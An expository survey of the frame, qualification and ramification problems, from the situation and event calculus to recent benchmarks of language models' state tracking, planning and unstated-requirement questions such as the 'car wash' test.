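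Stating one general constraint, that whatever is in the cup is where the cup is, seems simpler. But if the other axioms still imply that the spoon stays both at the counter and in the cup when the cup moves, adding the constraint produces a contradiction. If the programmer instead lets the spoon's fluents change, the constraint doesn't determine how they change, because it holds whether the spoon travels with the cup or falls out and stays behind.

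Lespérance's example is two blocks glued together. A constraint that glued blocks are always next to each other suggests that moving one will move the other. But if the second block is bolted to the floor, the same constraint means that nobody can move the first. So a program also needs to know which things depend on which, and the frame problem's solution doesn't provide that information.

Many programs use what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy: they update the facts that an action is known to have changed and leave the rest alone. A robot fetching a cup would update the cup's location and ignore a spoon irrelevant to its goal, which becomes a problem if someone later asks for the spoon.

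Philosophers used the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a robot could establish that it had revised all the beliefs an action affects without checking everything it knows. The spoon example also raises this question. Fodor compared it to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, and it is close to Bar-Hillel's earlier question about how to pick out the relevant facts. Neither Reiter's axioms nor the other technical solutions answer the broader question. Davis thinks that philosophers and psychologists misunderstood the term, though he agrees that their problem is important.

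### Preconditions nobody can finish listing

The successor state axioms give the effects of an action if it happens, but not whether it can happen. Brachman and Levesque treat these as separate tasks. The distinction matters in one of their examples, where the axioms imply that object B is unbroken after a robot picks up A, picks up B, drops B, repairs B and drops A. Under another of their axioms, a robot can't pick anything up while it is holding something, so if one robot does all of this, it can't pick up B in the second step.

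The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action depends on. To pour tea into a cup, someone needs tea in the pot, an unblocked spout, and a cup that is the right way up, with no saucer on top and no hole in the bottom. Davis gives a similar list for starting a car, which requires a key, fuel and a charged battery, but also no chewing gum in the ignition and no potato in the tailpipe. McCarthy points out in his notes that with a little imagination one can always invent an obstacle nobody has thought of.

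A programmer writing down the preconditions has two unsatisfactory choices. One is to state only that pouring *requires* tea and an upright cup. The program can then prove that pouring is impossible when the pot is empty, but it can never prove that pouring is possible. The other is to state that pouring is possible *if and only if* those conditions hold, as Reiter's solution does. The program can then make plans, but it will wrongly conclude that pouring is possible when a saucer covers the cup.

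People assume there is no saucer or potato unless they have reason to think otherwise, so the natural remedy is another default, under which the program would treat an action as possible unless it has information about an obstacle. Davis warns that this default needs the same care as the one about persistence. Even if it works, somebody still has to supply the fact that a saucer obstructs pouring, and the program has to apply that fact when it detects the saucer.

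### Plans and stories

The situation calculus suits planning because it treats time as branching. One branch leads from the initial situation, S₀, to the situation after filling the cup, another leads to the situation after dropping it, and each of those situations branches in turn. To plan, a program looks for a situation in which its goal is true. The actions that lead there from S₀ are the plan.

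Some researchers go further than Davis and define a situation as the sequence of actions itself. A contributor to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997) insists that a situation is a history, not a snapshot. On this view, filling the cup and then carrying it leads to a different situation from carrying it and then filling it, even if the kitchen looks the same at the end. This makes each plan an object in the language, which lets a program reason about the plan as well as its outcome.

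But every branch is hypothetical. Stories consist mostly of facts about which actions actually happened, when, and how long they took, and Brachman and Levesque say their version can't express these facts.

In 1986, Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot designed the event calculus for stories. It has a single timeline, and its basic statements are that an event happens at a certain time, that an event initiates a fluent, and that an event terminates a fluent. A fluent holds if an earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since. Suppose Ana fills her cup at 8:00, answers the phone at 8:05 and drinks her tea at 8:10. At 8:07 the cup is full, because filling it initiated that fluent and answering the phone didn't terminate it.

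Reasoning about actions needs its own default assumption, that nothing happened except what the story mentions or implies. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan uses McCarthy's method of assuming as little as possible, but in a form that reduces to ordinary deduction. He applies it to standard test problems with indirect effects, uncertain effects, simultaneous actions and continuous change.

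Continuous change needs an extra mechanism, because a rising water level doesn't persist. Davis describes a version in which the programmer can exempt a fluent from persistence and give a formula for its value instead. His example is the height of a hot-air balloon while the heater is on. The water level in a kettle under a running tap would work the same way.

Davis and Marcus consider the event calculus unsuitable for planning because its single timeline cannot represent alternative courses of events. The contributor to the news journal describes a workaround in which the program starts from the goal and looks for a set of events that would account for it. Davis and Marcus found in 2015 that, even for stories, researchers had had only limited success in applying the event calculus to ordinary text.

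### What an ordinary kitchen adds

Everyday events in a kitchen violate all five of the assumptions under which Davis and Marcus called action and change well understood. Several things happen at once, as when the kettle boils while someone washes a cup, and a cup may slip halfway to the table. Tea gets cold without anyone doing anything to it. A cup that falls on a wooden floor may or may not break. A housemate may drink the tea, or have plans for the last of the milk. Often the only way to find out whether there is any milk is to open the fridge, an action taken to gain information.

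Researchers have theories that allow for chance, several actors and actions that gather information, but such extensions have drawbacks. The situation calculus, for example, is awkward for describing a person using both hands independently, such as holding a cup in one and pouring with the other. McDermott proposed a logic in 1982 that handles this easily because its events can overlap. But Davis reports that it needs more kinds of axioms, and more complicated ones, and is apparently much harder to use in automated planning.

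People also describe the same behavior at several levels. In an example from Davis and Marcus, someone is simultaneously getting to know their partner's parents, cooking dinner for four, making pasta primavera, chopping a zucchini, cutting once through the zucchini, and lowering a knife at about a foot per second while holding the zucchini still with the other hand.

Logicians can connect some of these levels. Brachman and Levesque describe a programming language, GOLOG, that builds complex actions out of simple ones using instructions such as "if" and "while". Chopping a zucchini could then be written as "while there is a large piece left, cut it", and its effects would follow from the successor state axioms for a single cut.

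Getting to know someone's parents is much harder to define as a sequence of smaller actions, because almost any sequence might work and none is sure to. The levels also affect each other in ways that no definition of chopping would include. For example, a cook who slices off a finger may fail to impress the parents. Davis and Marcus considered reasoning across these levels a substantially unsolved problem.

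## How well language models keep track of a changing situation

A program that uses the situation calculus applies axioms written by a person to work out what an action changes. A language model usually gets only a description in ordinary English and has to work out the changes itself. Researchers mostly test this in small artificial worlds, such as blocks on a table, because a program can compute the right answer to every question about them.

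Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a green block and a yellow block beside them on the table. Someone moves red onto green, then yellow onto blue, then red onto yellow. Which blocks now have nothing on top of them?

| Moment | Blocks on other blocks | Nothing on top | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red on blue | red, green, yellow | misreading the description and placing red beside blue |
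| After red moves onto green | red on green | red, blue, yellow | missing that blue is now uncovered |
| After yellow moves onto blue | red on green, yellow on blue | red, yellow | rejecting the move because blue still seems covered |
| After red moves onto yellow | red on yellow, yellow on blue | red, green | leaving green out of the answer |

The answer is red and green. A mistake in one row usually makes the rows below it wrong, so small error rates compound. If a model updates the situation correctly after 95% of actions and its mistakes are independent, it will get through three actions without a mistake 86% of the time, but through nineteen only 38% of the time.

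### Tests from 2023 and 2024

TRAC, a 2023 set of about 15,000 true-or-false questions, uses only worlds like this one, with a few blocks and a few actions. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test, built from eight worlds that the International Planning Competition had used for automated planning programs. Besides blocks, these include trucks that deliver crates, robots that carry balls, and satellites. Its questions follow sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and some are true-or-false while others require a free-form answer.

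| Question type | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One object's properties | What is true of ball 2 now? | 73.55% |
| The whole situation | What is true now? | 65.63% |
| Effects of one action | What will be true if the vehicle moves from location 11 to 10? | 62.38% |
| Possible actions | Which actions can someone take now? | 58.73% |
| Combined questions | What was true of the satellite before the first impossible action? | 51.19% |
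| Numerical questions | How many actions are possible now? | 33.16% |

These scores are dated, since they come from GPT-4o and two Llama models from 2024, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Longer sequences barely affected GPT-4o, which answered 60% of the free-answer questions correctly after one action and 57% after nineteen. But even after one action, it answered only 27% of the free-answer questions about possible actions and 11% of the numerical ones correctly. Many of these questions require finding everything that fits a description, so one omission can make the answer wrong.

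As the sequences got longer, the models also made more mistakes about permanent facts, such as which locations are connected. They did not get worse at properties that the actions changed directly. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked the permanent facts because no action mentioned them.

The researchers then added indirect effects. In the blocks world, for example, a block now counted as "stable" if it was on the table with nothing on top. Moving another block off it could therefore make it stable, even though the description of the move didn't include stability. On free-answer questions about such properties, GPT-4o got none right and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4%.

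Those two figures come from very few questions. The published standard errors imply that o1-preview got about 7 of 38 right. Both models did much better on true-or-false questions about indirect effects. GPT-4o scored between 57% and 81%, depending on the length of the sequence, and o1-preview between 71% and 86%. Some of the difference comes from luck, since guessing would score 50%. But GPT-4o's written answers often didn't mention the added properties, even though the prompt explained them. It seems to have failed partly because it didn't look for indirect effects unless the question named one.

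Later models show a similar difference between recognizing an answer and producing one. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) contains true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about planning problems, and a successor, ACPBench Hard, contains similar questions without answer options. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on both kinds of question. On questions about what an action would change, average accuracy was about 85% for true-or-false questions and 46% for open-ended ones.

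The largest models did better than that average. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B got 76% of the open questions about effects right and 93% of those about checking a plan. It scored only 39% when it had to list every possible action, which was also a weak point for GPT-4o in 2024.

### Updating the whole situation after each action

One way to help a model is to make it fill in something like the blocks table row by row. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, do this in three stages, using a language model for each:

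1. The model extracts the starting situation, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate request gives the model the current situation, the rules of the world and that action. The model checks that the action is possible and writes out the new situation, including every object that hasn't changed.
3. The model compares the question with the final situation and answers.

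In the blocks example, the request about moving red onto yellow would describe only the situation after the second move, so the model wouldn't have to keep track of where red was at the start or work through the earlier moves again.

On the questions they used from TRAC, this raised GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to 100%. Some of their scores were already close to that, but GPT-4o-mini had got only 73% of the questions about whether actions were possible. Results on the longer problems from ActionReasoningBench varied much more:

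| Model | World and question type | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mystery (vehicles and fuel), effects | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mystery, effects | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Visitall (a robot visiting locations), whole situation | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Satellite, possible actions | 57% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Grippers (robots carrying balls), effects | 85% | 60% |

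DeepSeek-V3 had the best results overall, while GPT-4o-mini often did worse than with a plain question. Rewriting the whole description after each action gives a weaker model more chances to make mistakes, and later requests depend on what it wrote earlier. In Visitall, the starting description lists every connection between locations, and Wu and Liu suspect that copying all of them made the updates less reliable. But judging from the percentages, GPT-4o's drop in Visitall seems to have involved only about 15 questions.

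Much of the gain may not require separate requests. Adding two worked examples to an ordinary prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 52% to 91% on the effects questions in Mystery. Wu and Liu left out the numerical and combined questions and corrected many wrong labels in the answer key, so their scores aren't comparable with the original ones. They think more of the labels may be wrong.

### Whether "frame problem" is the right name

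Wu and Liu read the wrong answers and sorted many of the mistakes into three long-standing problems. The frame problem covered cases where an unrelated object changed, or where an object that should have changed didn't. The ramification problem covered missed indirect effects, such as a block becoming clear when someone removes the one above it. The qualification problem covered cases where a model added an extra precondition or failed to recognize that the stated ones were met.

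The name "ramification problem" fits well, because the model has to infer an effect that the action's description leaves out. The name "qualification problem" fits poorly. Nobody can list every precondition of a real action, but the prompt in these worlds does, so a model that adds another is misreading the rules.

Whether the term "frame problem" applies is harder to judge. Nobody has to write frame axioms for a language model, since it holds no explicit rules of that kind. The model still has to work out what stays the same, and the errors about unrelated objects show that it can fail to do so. But the opposite error, where the model leaves an object unchanged when it should have changed, could have many causes, including a simple lapse in copying.

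The name describes part of the task but doesn't explain the mistakes. ProRAC's fix is also closer to the old STRIPS approach than to Reiter's axioms, since it carries a complete list of facts from one situation to the next.

Other researchers use the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of picking out relevant facts. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models to guide someone to a library in a city where, among other things, mimosas are in bloom and an apartment building may collapse. The models had to decide which facts mattered for the route, and several commercial ones scored well. This task concerns Bar-Hillel's question about choosing premises and has little to do with whether a model can follow nineteen actions. The study used only one scenario and a scale that Oka designed, so it is weak evidence that models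 choose relevant facts well in general.

### Why many changes are hard to follow in one pass

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position can take in information from earlier positions. The model goes through its layers once for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it can do no more operations one after another for a story with three thousand actions than for a story with three.

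How much this matters depends on the kind of change. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, distinguish four levels, using variables in a computer program. Each has a rough equivalent in a kitchen:

| Level | In a program | In a kitchen | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | The cup is blue. | the only statement about it |
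| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | Someone puts the cup on the counter, and later on the table. | the latest statement |
| Changed relative to itself | x = x + 5 | Someone adds two spoons to the drawer. | the starting value and all later changes |
| Exchanged | swap x and y | Someone swaps two covered cups. | all the changes, in the right order |

A model may only have to find the last sentence that mentions a cup's location to say where the cup is. But if several covered cups are swapped many times, it has to combine the swaps to say which one hides a coin.

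Theorists have studied the version with five objects because it is as hard as any problem of its kind. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the main result. If the standard conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects over sequences of every length. Roughly, the conjecture is that some problems need circuits whose depth grows with the input, even if very slowly.

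The theorem is about sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain every failure on a short one. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B two rearrangements of five items and asked for the result without written reasoning. It got 3 of 100 right and usually gave the latest rearrangement as its answer. A much smaller Qwen model got 296 of 299 right with a single rearrangement but 2 of 299 with two. A 27-billion-parameter network should have enough layers to combine two rearrangements. More likely, its training had not taught it to do this without writing out the steps.

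Small networks can learn to track many changes in one pass. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, giving them the correct arrangement after each rearrangement. Most of their experiments started from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The best-trained models were almost always right on sequences up to about the length used in training, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones.

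To find out how the networks did this, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement from each layer's activations. They also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then copied in activations from the original sequence to see which ones restored the original answer. The number of rearrangements the network had combined roughly doubled with each layer, rather than rising by one as it would if each layer applied a single rearrangement.

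This pattern fits a method that combines neighboring actions in groups. With four rearrangements, a network can use the fact that

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

where a₁a₂ means doing a₁ and then a₂. One layer works out the two pairs and the next combines them. After *l* layers, the network can have combined 2<sup>l</sup> actions, so 100 actions need about seven layers and 1,000 need about ten. It doesn't get the final arrangement by updating the one just before it, as someone following the cups would.

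Some of the networks also used a shortcut. Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, so counting the odd rearrangements in a sequence shows whether the final arrangement is even or odd. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements, and the network finds the right one among the rest by combining groups. Models that used this shortcut generally did worse than the others on longer sequences. Which method a model learned depended on its design, its earlier training and the order of the training examples.

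Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching patterns in the activations don't prove that a network uses exactly these methods. It is also unknown whether models use them for situations described in ordinary language. Other experiments suggest that models need favorable training to learn them. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on programs that rearranged variables and printed some of the values along the way. Transformers failed to learn the task, but some recurrent networks, which update a running summary as they read, did very well.

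### How written reasoning helps, and how far

A model can get around its fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps, because it then only has to apply the next change to the arrangement it just wrote. In Lee's test, the Qwen model got 3 of 100 right without visible reasoning and 96 when it wrote out its steps. It was still right on every sequence of 32 rearrangements, but at 256 it got the full series of arrangements right in only one of four attempts.

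Stronger models can keep track of much longer series of changes. Lee wrote documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, then asked ten models who was in each room at the end. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five of the longest documents right by reasoning alone. GPT-6.2 Sol and a version of Gemini 4 each got four. Four models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3.5-397B, got none.

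The amount of text needed rises with the number of swaps. Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 tokens (pieces of text) for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. Lee's alternative was to have the model list only who swapped with whom and let an ordinary program combine the swaps. With this method, all seven models Lee tested both ways at this length got every document right, and Sonnet took about 10 seconds per document instead of 136. This shows that the models could read each event and that combining the events was the difficult part. However, the swaps were all in one fixed format, and a simple text-matching program also got everything right without a language model.

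Petty and colleagues found that frontier models still have trouble with other long sequences. Their test, StateBench, uses the four levels of change in sequences of up to 64,000 changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easier levels, but they did no better than chance on the two harder ones once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

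Some of these failures may come from running out of tokens. When Lee repeated part of the test with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Opus correctly solved 17 of 30 problems in one set with self-referring changes and hit the limit on the other 13. Running out of tokens doesn't explain GPT-6 Sol's wrong answers on long problems with exchanges, because it finished 26 of 30 and got all 26 wrong. It solved one of the 30 with four times the token limit and more reasoning effort, and 27 when it could write and run a program.

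### From predicting effects to finding a plan

Planning requires finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, whereas predicting effects only requires following a given sequence. A planner may have to consider many sequences and abandon most of them. Someone who can say what happens after moving the red block may still not find the shortest way to rebuild a tower.

PlanBench, introduced in 2023, became a standard test of how well language models keep track of a changing situation. One of its worlds, Mystery Blocksworld, is the blocks world with misleading names, so a model can't rely on what it has read about stacking blocks. Early models did very badly on it, but newer ones have achieved nearly perfect scores on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average success rate of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on its own and 77% for the smaller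 GPT-5-mini on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld.

PlanBench problems are also small. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that its blocks problems have at most five blocks and never need more than 16 steps. They created 360 new problems in eight worlds from the 2023 planning competition, with as many as 477 blocks and plans that can exceed 1,000 steps. A separate program checked every plan. They also made a second version of the problems, replacing all the names of objects, properties and actions with random strings.

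| System | Solved with meaningful names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of that competition. Scorpion Maidu ran on one processor core for up to 30 minutes per problem, while the language models needed far more computing power. The models only had to find a plan that worked, and Corrêa and colleagues say that traditional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

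Removing the names doesn't change the logical problem, so the lower scores show that the models were using the meanings of words. A name such as "truck" may help a model recall how similar problems work, or it may make a long plan easier to follow. The scores fit both explanations. They also show that the stronger models depend less on names, since DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6%.

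Recognizing the disguised problems from training can't account for most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on them. Its written reasoning shows that it identified four of the eight worlds, including the blocks world. But it lost only seven problems in total across the four worlds it never identified, the same as its net loss across the four it did identify.

These results don't measure how well models reason about unstated conditions, which is part of common sense. The problem description gives every action's preconditions and effects, so an unmentioned obstacle, such as a saucer on top of a cup, can't interfere with a plan.

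A model can prove that a situation is reachable by finding one plan that leads to it, but to prove that a situation is unreachable, it has to rule out every sequence of actions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger models and longer reasoning improved predictions about the effects of actions but gave little consistent improvement on questions about what is possible at all. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 7% on open-ended questions about whether an action could ever become possible.

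Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen proven lists of the situations that could arise. Its accuracy on one set of reachability questions rose from 57% to 70%. When Qwen had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly or its program missed some situations.

The best commercial models do better on such questions when they reason for longer. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on abstract networks in which each step removes tokens (counters, like pieces in a board game) from some places and adds them to others. Models must work out, for example, how many different situations can arise within a given number of steps, whether a step can ever happen, and whether the system can get stuck. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol got 96.4% of the easy questions and 77.8% of the hard ones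 right, where guessing would score about 25%. At its medium setting, it got only 31.3% of the hard questions right.

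## Practical questions with an unstated requirement

The planning problems in the last section came with a complete list of what each action requires. People who ask for everyday advice leave out most of these requirements, and sometimes the answer depends on one they didn't mention. A question of this kind became famous in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive?

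### The car wash question

The reasoning takes only a few steps, but most of them rely on something the question leaves out:

1. The goal is a clean car.
2. A car wash can clean only a car that is there.
3. The car isn't there yet, because someone who could drive to the car wash must have the car with them.
4. Walking moves the person and leaves the car where it is, while driving moves both.
5. So the person should drive.

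The second step is the sort of precondition that makes the qualification problem hard, since hardly anyone would think to mention it. The rule of thumb that people usually walk short distances is a good one, but it also favors the wrong answer here. If the errand were buying coffee, a distance of 50 meters would be reason enough to walk, but the goal of this trip makes it an exception.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon. Its author had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. On February 19, 2026, four days after the post, the AI company Opper published a test of 53 models. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model received the question with no other instructions and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Opper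 asked every model once, and 11 chose "drive". It then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

The models were right in 106 of the 530 repeat trials (20%), about the same rate as in the first round. The repeats also showed which models were reliable. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, was right the first time and wrong in all ten repeats. The reasoning in its first answer had nothing to do with where the car was. It was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking pollutes more than driving. Its repeat answers gave the same argument but concluded that the person should walk.

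Opper also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Seven of the 53 models did better than that, and GPT-5, with seven right out of ten, did about as well. The short distance probably misled some people. Others probably clicked without thinking, but random clicking could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the participants had done it, which seems like too many.

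### Whether a right answer depends on the car

Sonar's first answer shows why one right answer is weak evidence. A model might also say "drive" because it treats driving as the safe choice in any question like this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *The Model Says Walk* by removing the requirement. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, they should walk, but a model that just favors driving will still say "drive".

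Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ by only a few words. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the sensible answer because a couch is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer. They then calculated a model's selectivity:

S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>

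Here p<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses that option when the requirement is gone. A model that always chooses the demanding option gets every question of the first kind right, but its selectivity is zero. These are the results for five of the ten models, as they stood in July 2026:

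| | Demanding option when required (p<sub>A</sub>) | Demanding option when not required (p<sub>R</sub>) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best models came close to the human score or slightly passed it. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. All ten models acted on a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 made only the first kind of mistake, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of car wash questions, where the unstated requirement is real.

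The models still made the original mistake. When something had to be present at the destination, the ten models chose the right option 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. One question asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. The models chose "drive", the right answer, 46% of the time on average.

The pattern was similar on a larger, less carefully matched set of questions from the same researchers, which covers five kinds of requirement. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on questions where something had to be present, but 91.0% when the proposed method couldn't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot, and 83.9% when the business didn't offer the service, such as a gas station that doesn't repair tires. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue got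 weaker, for instance when the car wash was about two miles away instead of 50 meters from the front door.

To see how distance and the need for the car combine, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities that seven open models gave to each answer. They used 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers, and compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop. For each distance d they calculated

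s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so that a positive score favors walking. If a model treated the car as indispensable, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car wash scores rose and fell with distance much as the coffee shop scores did, only lower by a roughly constant amount. At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car had some effect, but a score of 4.9 still means that the model considered "walk" about 134 times as probable as "drive". It switched to driving at 2 kilometers for the car wash and at 5 kilometers for coffee.

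Only GPT-OSS-120B favored driving to the car wash at every distance. Its initial preference for walking was weak, only 0.9 for coffee 10 meters away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to reverse it. The researchers took these measurements without letting the models write anything first, which limits what they show about ordinary use. In Opper's test, which required models to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in ten tries.

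Li and colleagues acknowledge that the publicity may have raised the models' scores through contamination, which is another reason to vary the question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 new requests that can't be carried out, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a gas station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each includes prices, distances or other numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't go on to produce a plan.

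Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models in this July 2026 test, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, passed only 14.4%. The two tests differ in that CORE-100 offers two options, one of which always works. But the main reason for the low scores may be that Wu and colleagues used a form of adversarial filtering, rewording requests that a strong model handled too easily and keeping the versions that caused failures. They say the test can't estimate how often these failures happen in everyday use.

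The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did the task without mentioning a problem in 28.6% of cases. In another 44.0%, it identified the problem but did the task anyway. Opper's test produced a few similar answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still have been at home.

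### Accuracy and consistency in BrainBench

A single question, even with variations, covers only one kind of mistake. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. One category has questions like the car wash one, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters away where someone will repair your boat. In another, the suggested tool is the thing that has broken. For example, if your internet connection is down, should you google how to fix it or call the provider? Other categories involve misleading wording, stereotypes, counting and requests that a model might take too literally.

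Tang gave the questions to eight models in March 2026, without further instructions, and had another language model mark the answers. Accuracy is the share of all answers that were right, and consistency is the share of questions a model got right every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
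| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

The gap between the two columns shows how much a model's answers to the same question vary. A model with 75% accuracy could always get the same 75% of questions right, in which case its consistency would also be 75%. Or it could have a 75% chance on every question, and then it would get only about 6% of them right ten times in a row. The models in the table are much closer to the first case, so most of their mistakes are repeatable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking were about equally accurate, but Haiku was less consistent.

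It is unclear how many times each model answered each question. Tang describes ten runs of 100 questions, which would make 1,000 answers per model, but reports totals out of 300. The category results also fit three runs better than ten, because they are multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be with three answers to each of five questions. The number of runs affects consistency, because three right answers in a row are easier to get than ten. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right three times in a row 73% of the time and ten times in a row 35% of the time. If there were only three runs, the gap between accuracy and consistency would probably be wider over ten.

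The eight models averaged 40% on unstated physical requirements, which tied for the lowest score of any category. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got none of these questions right, so they were not guessing, and the other six averaged 53%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered Opper's question correctly every time, got 73%. Each category had only five questions, so one badly worded question could change a category's score by up to 20 points.

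Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but didn't test any people on them, and the 71.5% in Opper's poll is a reason to be cautious about that description. On three of the questions, no model ever gave the expected answer, and without human scores it is hard to tell whether the expected answers are right.

Average accuracy was similar on a Chinese translation of the questions, at 64.0% compared with 66.6% in English. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking did better in Chinese, and its 83.3% was the highest score in either language. So the English wording alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

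### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, raised accuracy on BrainBench by 3.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. These gains amount to nine and ten more correct answers out of 300, and could easily be due to chance.

Scores on some types of question changed more than the averages, in both directions. On questions about what someone really means by a remark, Opus gained 33.3 points and GPT-5.4 gained 26.7. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics and 13.3 on questions with several negations, while Opus lost 20.0 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. Tang calls this an overthinking paradox and suggests that a model's first idea is sometimes right, but the model abandons it after further reasoning.

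This may well happen, but the evidence for it here is weak. If each category score comes from 15 answers, GPT-5.4's loss on physics is four answers. With 20 categories and two models, some drops of that size are likely even if thinking has no effect. On unstated physical requirements, GPT-5.4 gained the equivalent of two answers and Opus lost one.

One of the reasons Opper collected comes closer to showing such a case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash anyway, which is the decisive fact, but it still chose "walk". On the other hand, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was right eight times out of ten, while the version that doesn't was never right.

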